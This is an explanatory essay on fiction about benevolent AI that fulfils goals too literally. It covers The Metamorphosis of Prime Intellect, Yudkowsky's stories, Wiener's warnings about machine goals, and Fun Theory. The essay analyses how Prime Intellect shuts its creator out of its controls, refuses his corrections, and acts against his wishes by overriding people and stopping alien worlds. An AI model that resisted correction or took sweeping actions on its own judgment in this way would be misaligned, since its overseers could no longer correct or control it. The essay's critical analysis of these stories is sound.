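# Fiction in which benevolent AI satisfies human values too literally

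## What a failed utopia is and where the stories come from

A failed utopia is a future that was designed to be good for people and meets its designer's stated aim, but lacks something people value. The phrase comes from "Failed Utopia #4-2", a 2009 short story by the American writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Two other works are about the same situation: Roger Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, written in 1994 and published online in 2002, and Yudkowsky's novella "Three Worlds Collide", also from 2009.

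In each of these stories, a benefactor has enormous power and bears people no ill will. Its goal sounds good when stated in a sentence, but what it does horrifies the people it sets out to help. In Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, the computer may not let a human being come to harm, and it makes everyone immortal. Williams writes in the jacket copy that the heroine, Caroline, can then have anything she wants "except the sense that her life has meaning". In "Failed Utopia #4-2", an AI assigned to make people happy separates every husband from his wife and gives each of them a partner who suits them better. The aliens of "Three Worlds Collide" pity humans for their pain and propose to alter them so they no longer feel it.

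Failed utopias differ from most fiction about dangerous machines. In the *Terminator* films and Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), the machine is an enemy that wants people dead or suffering, and the problem is how to beat it or escape it. Other stories and thought experiments involve machines with no interest in people. The best known is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which would use up the Earth, including its inhabitants, for raw material. Making the machine care about people is the obvious remedy in both cases, but it would not prevent a failed utopia, because the benefactor already cares, in its way, and acts for that reason.

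A future can horrify people without having failed. Yudkowsky argued in *Eutopia is Scary* (2009) that even a successful future would shock people who arrived in it without time to adapt. He pointed to sixteenth-century crowds who watched a burning cat for entertainment, which few people today could bear to see. He distinguished his claim from the old idea that every utopia has a dark hidden flaw. A reader who recoils from one of these worlds may therefore be reacting to the absence of something valuable, or only to the world's strangeness. The definition above requires that something valuable really be missing, and readers of all three works have disagreed about whether it is.

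### The terms

A *terminal value* is something a person wants for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. Someone may want money to buy a train ticket, and the ticket to visit a friend, but want the friend's company for its own sake.

*Optimization* means searching among possible outcomes for the one that best meets a given goal. A commuter who tries every route to work and keeps the quickest is optimizing for travel time. She may end up on an ugly road because she didn't consider the view.

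A *proxy* is a stated or measurable goal that stands in for what someone actually wants. If a father hopes his daughter will come to love reading and pays her by the page, the number of pages is a proxy, and she may respond by racing through books with large print. Optimizing a proxy weakly often does little harm, because the easy ways to score well are usually ones its author had in mind, but stronger optimization also finds ways the author didn't intend.

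*Wireheading* is producing pleasure by acting directly on the brain or mind, regardless of what is happening in the person's life. The name comes from experiments in the 1950s in which rats with wires in their brains repeatedly pressed a lever to stimulate themselves. A milder, everyday case is a man who has lost his job and takes a pill that keeps him cheerful all evening, though he is still out of work.

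*Friendly AI* is Yudkowsky's term, from the early 2000s, for a superintelligent AI whose goals are good for humanity. "Friendly" describes the AI's goals, not its manner. A guide dog is similar in a small way, since it sees what its owner cannot and uses that advantage to get the owner safely across the road.

The stories are associated with two claims about human values. *Complexity of value* is the claim that what humans value for its own sake has many parts and no short description. If so, "keep people from harm" and "make people happy" each capture only part of what people want, however broad they seem. *Fragility of value* is the claim that a future optimized for most of those parts but not all could lose most of its worth. The second claim is stronger, and a person can accept the first without it.

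### From the monkey's paw to the machine

Stories about wishes that go wrong are very old. The best-known version in English is W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw" (1902), in which a soldier back from India brings a friend a dried paw that grants its owner three wishes. The friend wishes for £200. Soon afterwards, a man from the factory where the friend's son works comes to report that the machinery has killed the son. The company admits no responsibility but offers the family £200. The second wish is for the son to come back. When something knocks at the door, the father uses the third wish to send it away.

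The father did want £200, and he got it. He did not add the condition that his son must not die for it, because nobody asking another person for a favour would think to mention that. But the wishes in Jacobs's story are supposed to go badly. A holy man put the spell on the paw to teach people that fate rules their lives and that they interfere with it to their sorrow.

Jack Williamson's novelette "With Folded Hands", published in the July 1947 issue of *Astounding Science Fiction*, is about robots called humanoids that have one directive, to serve and obey and to guard men from harm. They take over the housework and the driving, then the jobs, and they forbid any pastime in which a person might get hurt. Their inventor, Sledge, built them to protect against another war after his earlier discoveries had led to a ruinous one. When he turns against them, they operate on his brain, as they can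 do to anyone who objects, and he wakes up content. Williamson wrote the story after the Second World War and the atomic bombings of Japan, when he was worried that inventions made with the best intentions might prove disastrous in the long run. It has all the main elements of the failed utopia: a rule written by a well-meaning person, and machines that follow it faithfully into a life nobody would have chosen.

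Thirteen years later, in the *Science* article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) used the wish tale to warn about real machines. Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He disputed the assumption that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it, and that its owner can therefore always step in and change its course.

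Wiener's counterexample was a program for playing checkers. The simplest kind scores each feature of a position, such as the pieces gained or lost and their freedom to move, adds the scores and makes the move with the highest total. An opponent can learn such a program's habits and beat it. A learning program periodically reviews its past games, works out which weighting of those features would have correlated best with winning, and plays on with the new weights. Wiener reported that after ten to twenty hours of play and training, such programs could clearly beat their programmers. The programmer still sets the goal of winning, but can no longer foresee how the program will pursue it.

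Wiener added that a machine may work so fast that it finishes its task before anyone understands what it is doing, and criticism then comes too late to help. In one of his examples, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum productivity, and its owner may go bankrupt from unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. In a more serious example, a machine learns to wage nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine could win by those rules and sacrifice the nation's survival.

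Wiener retold "The Monkey's Paw" alongside the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom goes on fetching water until the boy nearly drowns, and the *Arabian Nights* story of a fisherman who frees a genie from its bottle. He thought all three assumed that magic is literal-minded. He concluded that when people use a machine they cannot interrupt in time, they had better be sure its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". If people can still intervene, a machine with the wrong purpose usually does limited harm, such as filling a warehouse with unwanted bottles. In a failed utopia, people cannot intervene, and the machine has the whole human species in its care.

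The three tales don't all fit his point equally well. The genie in the bottle has vowed to kill whoever lets it out, so careful phrasing could not have protected the fisherman. The paw's spell is meant to teach a lesson. Only the broom takes its instructions literally. It wishes the apprentice neither well nor ill, and carries water because he told it to.

A designed machine is closer to the broom. A wisher in a folk tale chooses the words of the wish but not the genie's character, whereas the builder of a machine decides what it will want, so he faces no malice unless he put it there. "Failed Utopia #4-2" makes this change of roles explicit when its AI tells its own history as a fairy tale about a "wise fool" who finds an infant genie in a lamp. He knows all the stories about misphrased wishes, and he thinks he can avoid the wishers' fate by raising the genie himself and teaching it what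 to want. Another character has to explain that the genie is a computer program.

Because the AI in these stories is not malicious, the fault lies in how its goal is worded. A friend doing someone a favour can fill in whatever the request left out, because the two of them want mostly the same things. A machine that optimizes a stated goal has only that goal to go on, so it will give up anything the goal doesn't mention for even a slight gain in the score. Nobody told Williamson's humanoids that people might want to take risks, so they treated every risk as harm. Adding a clause about risk would have fixed that omission but not the others.

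### Three works and where they appeared

Williams began his novel in 1982 as a student, put it aside because he had no ending, and wrote it in 1994. He found no publisher until 2002, when it appeared on the discussion site Kuro5hin. Williams wrote essays and stories for the site from 2001 to 2007 under the name localroger. Kuro5hin's founder, Rusty Foster, hosted the novel, and Williams later moved it to his own site. Kuro5hin went offline for good in 2016.

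By the time the novel was published, its subject had its own terminology. In an essay for the novel's website, *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, Williams described his plot as one in which a programmer gets "Friendliness" wrong. He added that the programmer, Lawrence, does not know about later research on how to design a machine's goals, because the crisis in the book takes place in about 1988. Williams wrote the story before that research existed, so he cannot have meant it to illustrate anyone's theory of Friendly AI. But he and Yudkowsky could both draw on older fiction about robots and wishes, which makes the likeness between their stories less surprising.

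Yudkowsky's two stories were written as part of an argument. He published both on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson, because LessWrong, which now hosts them, had not yet opened. They appeared during a long series of essays on what a good future would contain, a subject he called Fun Theory. He wrote "Failed Utopia #4-2" in a single night and posted it on 21 January 2009, the day after an essay whose ideas it dramatizes. "Three Worlds Collide" followed in eight instalments from 30 January, immediately after his essay "Value is Fragile". The novelist Peter Watts praised the novella in *In Praise of Baby-Eating* (2009) while it was still being serialized. He quoted Yudkowsky's explanation that it was meant to illustrate points about "naturalistic metaethics", the attempt to explain what moral claims are about without appealing to anything outside the natural world.

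"Three Worlds Collide" also differs from the other stories in that it contains no AI. The first instalment, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, opens by describing "an impossible outcome, where AI never worked", in which humanity has survived and reached the stars by other means. The would-be benefactors are an alien species. Because they have a plan for humanity, they can fill the role of the designer in the definition, but no programmer chose their goals, and the trouble can't be traced to a badly worded instruction. The human characters have to deal with aliens whose minds are already formed and whose kindness differs from their own.

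## Safety rules in strict order: The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect

Lawrence, the programmer in Williams's novel, has spent ten years building a series of thinking computers that he calls Intellects. He does not want anyone to turn them into weapons, so he gives them the Three Laws of Robotics. The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov devised these for the robots in his stories and first set them out in full in "Runaround" (1942):

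1. A robot may not harm a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm.
2. A robot must obey human beings, unless obeying would break the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless doing so would break the First or Second Law.

Almost everything that goes wrong in the book follows from the second half of the First Law and from that law's priority over the others. Williams warns on the novel's front page that it contains extreme sex and violence.

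### How Lawrence builds the Laws in

An Intellect stores what it learns in the Global Association Table, a huge web of linked concepts that the machine writes itself. Lawrence ties the Laws so closely into this web that an Intellect probably couldn't speak or reason without them. He also keeps the source code secret. The armed forces can copy an Intellect, but they can't strip out its Laws and use it to guide missiles.

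At a public demonstration, a reporter asks Intellect 39 what it would do if Lawrence were drowning half a mile offshore and a convicted murderer a quarter of a mile offshore. It answers that it would save the murderer, because it would be more likely to reach him in time, but that in a real case it would also consider the danger he posed to other people. When only the First Law is at stake, the machine sensibly estimates its chances of saving each person and treats all lives as equal. Under the Second Law, however, its owner's orders take priority over a stranger's.

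The two Laws first seriously conflict after the chip company ChipTec pays for a much larger machine, Prime Intellect. During a live television show, a man with a rifle shoots at the monitor displaying Prime Intellect's face, and from then on it refuses to appear with Lawrence in public. Lawrence orders it to, but it says it cannot, even though he is its creator and is willing to take a risk that falls on him alone. He finds the refusal annoying but also very good, since it is the first time any machine has put the First Law into practice. He considers using the Debugger, a tool for inspecting and editing the table, to delete the link between live television and snipers, but he is too proud of the machine to do it.

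### From one patient to everyone

A machine can obey the First Law's ban on causing harm by doing nothing, but the law also requires it to prevent harm, and that duty grows with the machine's abilities. Lawrence never had to ask how much harm there was to prevent, because a computer that can only talk has few ways of preventing it.

That changes in an afternoon, after ChipTec decides to close the project because its military customers have no use for a machine that won't kill. Prime Intellect looks for a discovery valuable enough to save Lawrence's job and itself. It studies the physics behind its chips, which signal to each other instantly, and finds that the same effect lets it move and reshape matter at any distance.

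Lawrence opens the Debugger and tries to add three prohibitions to the First Law, each with "severity two", one step below causing a death. Prime Intellect may not alter a person's body or position without permission. It may not interpret the contents of a person's mind to understand or predict what they will do. It may not use technology to manipulate a person's surroundings without permission. The software accepts the first two but rejects the third because it conflicts with something Prime Intellect is already doing under the First Law. Lawrence remembers there is a hospital less than two kilometres away.

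In the hospital, Caroline Hubert, who is 106 and full of tumours, has just received a fatal dose of morphine. Her nurse, AnneMarie Davis, has been stealing her painkillers for years, so the dose on her chart is far more than her body can take. Prime Intellect restarts her heart, then removes the morphine molecule by molecule, and then the cancer. Nobody has given it permission to alter her body, and Lawrence has just forbidden that. Presumably a severity-two violation cannot stop it when the alternative is a death.

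Caroline is still frail, and Prime Intellect needs more computing power to work out why, so it builds itself an extension out of scrap silicon. It reads a medical encyclopaedia and finds that she is simply old, and that everyone else on the planet will age the same way. After this, there is no obvious point at which it should stop intervening. It replaces every radioactive atom on Earth with a harmless one, eliminating all nuclear weapons, and explains that it "could see no positive reason to leave them in existence". When an officer pulls the trigger of a pistol aimed at Lawrence, the pistol disappears from his hand.

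In the largest step, which the characters call the Change, Prime Intellect moves humanity into Cyberspace, a simulated world that it runs, and brings back anyone who dies there. By the time Caroline confronts Lawrence in Williams's seventh chapter, people have lived this way for 590 years.

Lawrence had one chance to prevent it. In the first minutes, he thought of going down to the basement and tripping the circuit breakers. He believed this was the right thing to do but couldn't bring himself to do it because he loved the machine.

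### Strict priority as a decision rule

A strict ranking like Asimov's is also called a *lexical* ordering, after the way a dictionary sorts words by their first letters and uses the second letters only when the first are the same. Similarly, a machine with strictly ranked Laws first applies the First Law and chooses the option with the least expected harm. It considers the Second Law only when the expected harm is exactly equal.

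Let H(a) be the expected harm to people from option *a*, and D(a) the number of human requests that *a* leaves unmet. The machine prefers *a* to *b* if H(a) < H(b), or if H(a) = H(b) and D(a) < D(b).

Suppose all five billion people alive in 1988, when the Change takes place, ask Prime Intellect for a firework display. It calculates a 0.1% chance that one spectator will be burned.

| Option | Expected burns, H | Unmet requests, D |
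|---|---|---|
| Hold the display | 0.001 | 0 |
| Refuse | 0 | 5,000,000,000 |

Refusing has the lower H, so Prime Intellect refuses regardless of the second column. It would refuse even if the chance of a burn were one in a trillion.

A town council deciding about real fireworks weighs the risk of a burn against the disappointment of canceling, at least roughly. If each disappointed person counts as 1 and a burn counts as *W*, the council should cancel the display only if 0.001 × *W* is greater than five billion, which would make one burn worse than five trillion disappointments. Few people would set *W* that high, but strict priority is equivalent to setting it higher than any number.

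Lawrence had a good reason to want a rule like this: he wanted a machine that nobody could talk into killing. If a machine only gives great weight to not killing, a large enough crowd or a general with a good enough argument can still get it to kill. But a machine can fully obey a ban on killing and still do other things, whereas a duty to minimize all expected harm, including harm from accidents, illness and age, is never finished in a world like ours, so it always takes precedence over everything below it.

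Exact ties would also be very rare. Almost anything a person might ask for, such as a bicycle or a second helping, slightly changes somebody's risk of injury, so the Second Law would hardly ever matter if the ranking were applied consistently. Yet in Cyberspace, Prime Intellect grants nearly every wish because of the Change. Lawrence tells Caroline that few things affect the First Law any more, because nobody can suffer lasting injury. Prime Intellect overrode everyone until they were safe, but most options now tie at zero harm, so it can choose between them by obeying people.

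For each Law, Williams has Prime Intellect calculate an Action Potential, which is the impact under that Law of taking an action divided by the impact of not taking it. If this fraction falls below one, the machine must act. Restarting a stopped heart does almost no harm and leaving it stopped means a death, so that fraction is close to zero. The fraction shows only which choice is worse and by what proportion. Taken literally, the rule would force Prime Intellect to take an action that killed 99 people and saved 100, because the fraction would be 0.99.

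### Why Caroline can have pain but not death

In Cyberspace, Caroline is young again and famous as a Death Jockey, someone who dies for sport. She does this under a Death Contract, which an article on the novel in Kris Yotam's wiki describes as an understanding that Prime Intellect will not remove a person from danger until the instant of death. Prime Intellect then brings her back, whether she likes it or not.

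Prime Intellect's agreement to this is odd, given that it would not let Lawrence appear on television. In a 2024 review of the novel, Paul Samael explains that the Laws put human welfare first, so Prime Intellect will grant Caroline's wish for pain but not her wish for death. For the contract to be possible, Prime Intellect must also count pain she has agreed to as no harm at all. If it counted such pain as a harm, even one far smaller than death, the First Law would forbid it however often she asked.

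The prohibitions Lawrence added in the Debugger suggest how this could happen. Altering a person violates the First Law only if it is done without permission. Once Caroline gives permission, the First Law doesn't prevent the alteration, and the Second Law requires Prime Intellect to do what she asks. Death, which has a severity of one, is a violation even with permission. Lawrence tells her that when she dies, the First Law fraction drops to zero for a moment, and Prime Intellect resurrects her.

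Strict priority therefore makes the definition of "harm" very important, because a slight change to the definition can decide whether something is available on request or can't be had at all. If Prime Intellect instead weighed harm against people's wishes, a mistake in the definition would matter less, because a mild harm that someone badly wanted could still be allowed. Under its actual rule, Caroline can experience dying as often as she likes, but she can't die permanently, which a woman of 106 with terminal cancer might reasonably have wanted.

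If a Death Jockey changes her mind halfway through a contract and asks for help, Prime Intellect has two conflicting orders from the same person, which is a Second Law question. The original order stands because the fraction for breaking the contract is 1.06, just above the threshold of one. The fraction was 1.12 until a contract with no time limit ended with AnneMarie, the nurse who had stolen Caroline's drugs, permanently wireheading. It then fell to 0.99, and rose above one again only when Death Jockeys began to put time limits in their contracts. Most people in Cyberspace have never heard of these numbers, but differences of a few hundredths determine what they may do with their own lives.

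### Why Lawrence cannot repair his machine

Prime Intellect shut Lawrence out of the Debugger while it was treating Caroline. Since then he has been able to see its workings but not change them. He has spent much of the time alone on an island in Cyberspace, watching the numbers.

Prime Intellect refuses because the First Law outranks the Second. A request to edit the Laws is an order, so it falls under the Second Law. Any edit carries some chance, however slight, that the edited machine will protect people less well, and that risk falls under the First. Prime Intellect can therefore refuse Lawrence without distrusting him. Because he made it, his orders take precedence over other people's, but his authority gives them no weight against harm. Even a request just to see how the machine rewrote its own code at the time of the Change fails, with a fraction of 1.065.

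He also can't solve this by proposing a better definition of harm, because Prime Intellect would judge the proposal by the definition it already has. If he asked for a First Law that let people choose to die, Prime Intellect would treat the change as harmful because it would cause deaths.

Lawrence wanted the Laws to be hard to remove. When an officer complained before the Change that such a machine would be of limited use, Lawrence replied, "Good." He also told the officer that he couldn't remove the First Law himself without redoing ten years' work. He was thinking of other people who might want to change the Laws for bad reasons, but the same protection now works against him. Prime Intellect has no equivalent of the shutdown rule in "Failed Utopia #4-2", which depends on what 90% of humanity wants.

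### The other inhabited worlds

Caroline travels to Lawrence's island because she has learned that there was life on other planets and believes he murdered it. He answers that the aliens are "inactive" rather than gone, but admits they will probably never become active again. Prime Intellect has stopped all of them, across about four hundred worlds, on its own initiative and against Lawrence's wishes.

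Prime Intellect did so because the aliens might one day learn to do to humans what it has done to them. Lawrence calls this "a very small risk of a very great harm". He had also defined "human" in a way that excludes animals and aliens, so what happens to the aliens does not count as harm. The comparison has the same form as the one about the fireworks, with a tiny chance of disaster for humanity on one side and, under the First Law, nothing on the other. The Action Potential for stopping the aliens is zero divided by a small positive number, which is zero, and Prime Intellect must act.

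This outcome depended on both the narrow definition of "human" and the strict order of the Laws. If "human" had covered any thinking being, stopping four hundred worlds would have been a far greater harm under the First Law than the risk it removed. If the machine had weighed its Laws against each other, Lawrence's wish to spare the aliens might have outweighed so small a risk. He tried for centuries to persuade it. The episode is the novel's clearest case of a protective rule doing terrible damage, and no human asked for it or benefits from it in any way they would notice.

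### The argument that ends Cyberspace

Lawrence also shows Caroline the First Law fraction for reversing the Change. It is 4.6, meaning Prime Intellect calculates that a reversal would do 4.6 times as much harm as leaving things alone. The fraction has fallen from a much higher value because Prime Intellect is no longer sure what a human being is.

At first the definition of a human was easy, since humans had human bodies, human DNA and language. In Cyberspace, people turn themselves into animals or give up bodies altogether. Lawrence thinks that Prime Intellect now regards a human as something that began in a human body and still has desires for it to satisfy. Caroline points out that this is circular, because the Laws specify what the machine must do for humans, and it defines humans as whatever it does things for. The hardest case is the wireheads, who exist because of a gap in one of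 Lawrence's prohibitions. Prime Intellect may not interpret a person's mind to find out what would give them pleasure, but it will stimulate a particular neuron if the person names it. Wireheads find the right neurons by trial and error, and then spend all their time having them stimulated.

Caroline realizes that if these people are no longer human, Prime Intellect has in effect let them die. The number changes as she speaks directly to Prime Intellect.

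| What Prime Intellect hears | Fraction for reversing the Change |
|---|---|
| (before Caroline speaks) | 4.6 |
| She has not considered herself human since the Change, because people have nothing left to work for | 3.8 |
| A reversal might make some people human again, but it is too late for those like AnneMarie | 3.2 |
| Wireheads never come back, and Prime Intellect has to help anyone who asks to become one | 2.8 |
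| Given enough time, everyone will end up this way | 1.4 |
| So the Change will cause more deaths than it prevented | 1.12 |
| Lawrence says that he agrees with her | 1.002 |
| Lawrence asks it to begin finding the pleasure centre of his own brain | 0.999 |

Her opening complaint is about meaning and effort, but it changes the number only because she frames it as a doubt about whether she is still human. The rest of her argument is about how many people the Change has killed or will kill. She doesn't ask Prime Intellect to value freedom or purpose alongside safety, which would have been useless because its rules have no place for those values. Under a strict ranking, a consideration that is ranked lower or missing from the list can affect the outcome only if someone redescribes it as a case of the top-ranked one.

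Her claim that everyone will succumb in the end holds only if the yearly chance of succumbing does not shrink too fast. If each person has a constant 0.1% chance per year of becoming a wirehead, with no way back, the share who have avoided it after *n* years is 0.999 to the power *n*. That is about 55% after 600 years and less than 1% after 5,000, and it approaches zero. But people who have resisted for six centuries may be the kind who always will, in which case some could hold out forever. Neither Lawrence nor Prime Intellect raises this objection.

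Once the fraction is below one, Prime Intellect must reverse the Change. Lawrence has already told Caroline that it can't, because too few resources remain. He has also explained that a conflict with no solution could crash Prime Intellect, which consists of billions of copies arranged in a hierarchy. A crashed copy can recover only if one above it restarts it, and the copy dealing with Caroline and Lawrence is at the top. The house disappears, the sky boils and they both lose consciousness.

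They wake in an empty world, apparently mortal again. Williams writes in his essay on the novel that they find another day of life worth working for because they can't be sure of getting it. Caroline later discourages any interest in advanced technology, so some readers call the ending Luddite. Samael disagrees, and thinks she is reacting to her experiences rather than speaking for the author.

Williams supports that reading in *Technical Background*, where he writes that he likes technology and has no wish to join the couple in their new "paradise". He did not really agree with the story's gloomy view of technology when he wrote it, which he says is one reason he never tried very hard to publish it. He says the book ends on a question he cannot answer.

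Williams also suggests another reading of the last chapter. If Lawrence and Caroline were to wake up in Cyberspace in an unwritten Chapter 9, then Prime Intellect never broke. On this reading, it had learned that what people think they need is not always what they do need, and its apparent breakdown was part of a search for a way to keep them happy in the long run. It might go on to use some kind of controlled forgetting. In *So what happend to the Transmigration?*, Williams describes an outline for a sequel that starts by assuming everybody wakes up in Cyberspace, though he adds that it won't be quite that simple.

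On one reading, Prime Intellect broke, and people are free of it but exposed again to everything it had protected them from. On the other, it still works and has found a new way to look after them, by letting them believe they can die. That might cure the emptiness Caroline complains of, but it would also mean that Prime Intellect had stopped taking people's word for what they want. Williams expects that Caroline would be furious when she found out.

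### Williams's diagnosis

In his essay, Williams argues that the Three Laws don't distinguish between goals for a particular job and "supergoals", which define a machine's purpose and ethics. In his view, Prime Intellect has no ethical system, and its goals are framed in terms of immediate human desires. That might be adequate for a machine that only has to hold a convincing conversation, but not for one with godlike power. He blames Lawrence in particular, because the design would have allowed him to install something better and because he let the machine get out of control when he might have stopped it.

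The description of immediate desires fits the Second Law. Prime Intellect gives people what they ask for in the moment without considering what will become of them, which is how some end up as wireheads. But the description does not fit the First Law, which overrides people's desires. The aliens were stopped against Lawrence's wishes, and Caroline never asked to live forever. Williams calls the situation that shuts Lawrence out a "Second Law lock-out", although in the novel the First Law keeps him from changing anything. As designed, Prime Intellect gives too much weight to what people ask for in some matters and none in others.

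Adding an ethical system would not necessarily fix this. If Lawrence ranked it below the First Law, Prime Intellect would consult it only to break ties, so it could not have saved the aliens. If he ranked it above the First Law, it would have to specify how much danger is acceptable to preserve freedom or spare other species, which Lawrence had never worked out. The distinction between goals and supergoals still has some value. Prime Intellect has no larger end than preventing harm, but a machine that prevented harm as a means to a larger end could at least notice when doing so was defeating that end.

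Williams doubts that anyone could build the machine he describes. He wrote it as software that one clever person designs and debugs, which is how people in the 1970s and early 1980s expected artificial intelligence to be built. He now thinks that real machines will need something more like a childhood, and that their makers will not understand them well enough to install anything like Lawrence's registers. The novel is therefore better evidence about what happens if a machine follows strictly ranked rules exactly than about how likely such a machine is.

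In *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, Williams says that Lawrence's real failure was to build a machine that prevents him from fixing what is wrong. This is his most useful criticism, because it applies whichever rule turns out to be mistaken. But it would be hard to act on, because Lawrence could correct Prime Intellect only if his authority to change the Laws ranked above the First Law, and then anyone who gained that authority could order the machine to kill. Lawrence made the Laws so hard to remove partly to keep that power from the armed forces.

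## A life with nothing left to do

Caroline complains that people in Cyberspace have nothing left to work for. Prime Intellect grants almost any wish that injures nobody, so people can get nearly any result at once by asking. They can still make an effort, but nothing depends on it. A better definition of harm, or even perfect safety rules, would not change that.

Williams traces the problem to human nature. In his essay on the novel, he writes that fun and happiness are states, whereas life is a process. He thinks people enjoy solving a Rubik's Cube because completing the task changes them. A machine could hand them a solved cube, but that wouldn't change them.

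His evidence comes from card counters he knew in casinos, blackjack players who track the cards already dealt and bet more when the remaining ones favour them. The most skilled could count a whole table without thinking. They could barely contain their boredom as they won or lost tens of thousands of dollars an hour, because a spreadsheet had shown them that their winnings would rise reliably over time despite these swings. After the adventure of making their first million, they found the second a grind.

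One remedy would be to rewire people so that an unchanging life satisfies them. Williams thinks the wireheads in his novel did this to themselves, and he doesn't count them as still existing in any way that matters. The other is to keep growing, but he argues that anything that grows forever runs out of room. Immortal people would therefore also need what he calls "un-growth", which decay and death now provide. He suggests gradual forgetting, or a periodic reset like the one in the film *Vanilla Sky*. Any version that worked would be unpleasant, but he thinks people might have to accept that in exchange for a practically infinite amount of pleasantness.

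The argument about room is sound if taken literally. A mind with *M* bits of memory can be in at most 2 to the power *M* states. If it lives forever and never gains memory, it must eventually return to an earlier state, with no record of anything that happened in between. But even 1,000 bits allow about 10 to the power 301 states, so the argument gives no reason to expect this soon. The card counters got bored within a few years because blackjack is a small game.

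### Fun Theory

In his Fun Theory essays, from December 2008 and January 2009, Yudkowsky argues that someone could design a world without serious hardship that would be good to live in for a very long time. He agrees with Williams that a life of getting everything just by asking would be a poor one, but he treats this as a design problem.

*High Challenge* (2008) begins with a forecast in which machines do all the work and people play computer games to avoid boredom. The games take effort, so programmers write software to help with the hard parts. Then it seems simpler to make the games easy in the first place, and people end up staring forever at a screen that reads "YOU WIN". Each step removes something a tired player would be glad to lose. Yudkowsky writes that eternal laziness can sound like good news to someone who has to work tomorrow without being a good way to live.

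Yudkowsky distinguishes goals that concern only how things end up from goals that concern the whole course of events. Curing cancer is the first kind. If a researcher had spent twenty years looking for a cure and an alien offered her one for thirty dollars, she should take it, because the patients' suffering matters far more than her enjoyment of the search. But curing cancer can't occupy a civilization for millions of years, because the work ends once someone has done it. For the long run, he wants goals that are good to pursue as well as to achieve.

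A commenter on the essay objected that this distinction fails, because memories of the journey are physically part of the end state. If two women ended up in the same state, with identical memories of climbing a mountain, but one had climbed it and the other had bought the memory, Yudkowsky would say that only the climber had done something worthwhile. He holds that people can reasonably care about what is really happening, even when they could never tell the difference. In a race, he wants the runner's effort to be her own and no outside power to have picked the winner.

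*Complex Novelty* (2008) is about whether people could run out of new things to do. Yudkowsky starts from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, in which a man called Peer lives as software and has carved 162,329 table legs, having modified himself to greatly enjoy it. Yudkowsky finds this horrifying because the last leg taught Peer nothing he hadn't learned from the earlier ones.

Yudkowsky argues that learning is fun but also uses up the fun available, because nobody can discover the principles of the Rubik's Cube twice. Cleverer people get through such discoveries faster, but becoming cleverer also lets them enjoy problems that were previously beyond them, as humans can enjoy the cube and chimpanzees presumably can't. He guesses that if people keep getting more intelligent, worthwhile problems will come within reach quickly enough that they won't run out, though he has no estimate of how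 long each would keep anyone busy.

Yudkowsky finds some support in mathematics. A Turing machine is an idealized computer, and the Busy Beaver number for *N* is the largest number of steps that such a machine with *N* internal states can take before stopping. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. No single program can calculate every Busy Beaver number, so however much someone has learned about small machines, larger ones will eventually do something their methods can't predict. This suggests that insights never run out, but it doesn't show that they stay interesting, and Yudkowsky concedes that few people would want to spend eternity studying slightly larger Turing machines.

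Yudkowsky's answer to Williams also involves a loss, because people would have to become more intelligent and move on before they had explored more than a tiny fraction of what they could enjoy at their present level. He calls this as much tragedy as an improved existence could need. Williams finds the idea of fulfilment through augmented intelligence "entirely unconvincing", but his example of the card counters isn't evidence against it, because they had completely mastered a simple game, which *Complex Novelty* implies should be dull. *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) adds that superficial variety doesn't help, because a level of Super Mario Brothers with slightly different colours is still the same level.

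*Serious Stories* (2009) considers the argument that a good life needs pain, because a world without pain would contain no stories worth reading, and nobody would want to live in a world not worth reading about. Yudkowsky takes the argument seriously but points out that a good story and a good life meet different standards, since few people feel their lives are emptier because nobody has tried to kill them. Stories might also need only striving, not pain.

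Yudkowsky also discusses George Orwell's suggestion that people can't imagine happiness except as relief from effort or pain. If happiness required this contrast, people born unable to feel pain should find their lives flat, and Yudkowsky had never heard that they do. The philosopher David Pearce wants to abolish suffering and have people guided by different degrees of bliss. Yudkowsky leans towards what he calls the path of courage, which would keep broken legs and broken hearts but remove the kind of pain that destroys a person. He admits he may only be afraid of the bigger change, and he doesn't choose between the two in the essay.

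*Eutopia is Scary* suggests why designers tend to get such worlds wrong. Yudkowsky noticed that he had made his own serious proposals sound as safe and sober as possible. As an experiment, he invented a world meant to offend him, in which people hide science textbooks and consider it rude to discuss science in public, like giving away the end of a film. To his surprise, he found it very attractive. He began to wonder whether his safer visions were good news mainly for people in constant danger of death, and less suited to those who no longer feared it. Prime Intellect makes a similar mistake when it keeps organizing people's lives around dangers it removed centuries earlier.

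In *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), Yudkowsky objects to humans having to live alongside superintelligences. In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, artificial superintelligences called Minds run a civilization whose citizens live for about four hundred years in health and pleasure. The citizens play very complicated games that have no lasting consequences. Yudkowsky compares the Minds to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories, who could have defeated the White Witch without the four children.

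Banks's citizens justify their easy lives by the good works their civilization does for less advanced ones. Yudkowsky replies that the Minds could do this work better and faster, so it can't justify the humans' existence, and that eventually there will be no one left to rescue. He also rejects having the Minds hand out small roles to give people meaning. He would rather keep superintelligences out of human activities and let people grow into Minds themselves, or else create people who don't mind being outclassed.

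He still proposes a superintelligence, but one with no consciousness of its own, which would leave people to make their own future. A commenter described it as a computer that "can but will not" make all human effort superfluous. His solution works only if people can value an achievement while knowing that the superintelligence could have done it for them in an instant.

### Games when nothing needs doing

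The philosopher Bernard Suits had already argued that they can. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), a set of dialogues featuring the idle insect from Aesop's fable, he defines playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles.

His fuller definition has four parts. A game has a goal that can be described without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole. Players may use certain means to reach that goal. The rules forbid more efficient means, such as carrying the ball to the hole by hand. The players accept those rules just because the rules make the activity possible. A golfer who used a club because her doctor had ordered her to would not, in that respect, be playing.

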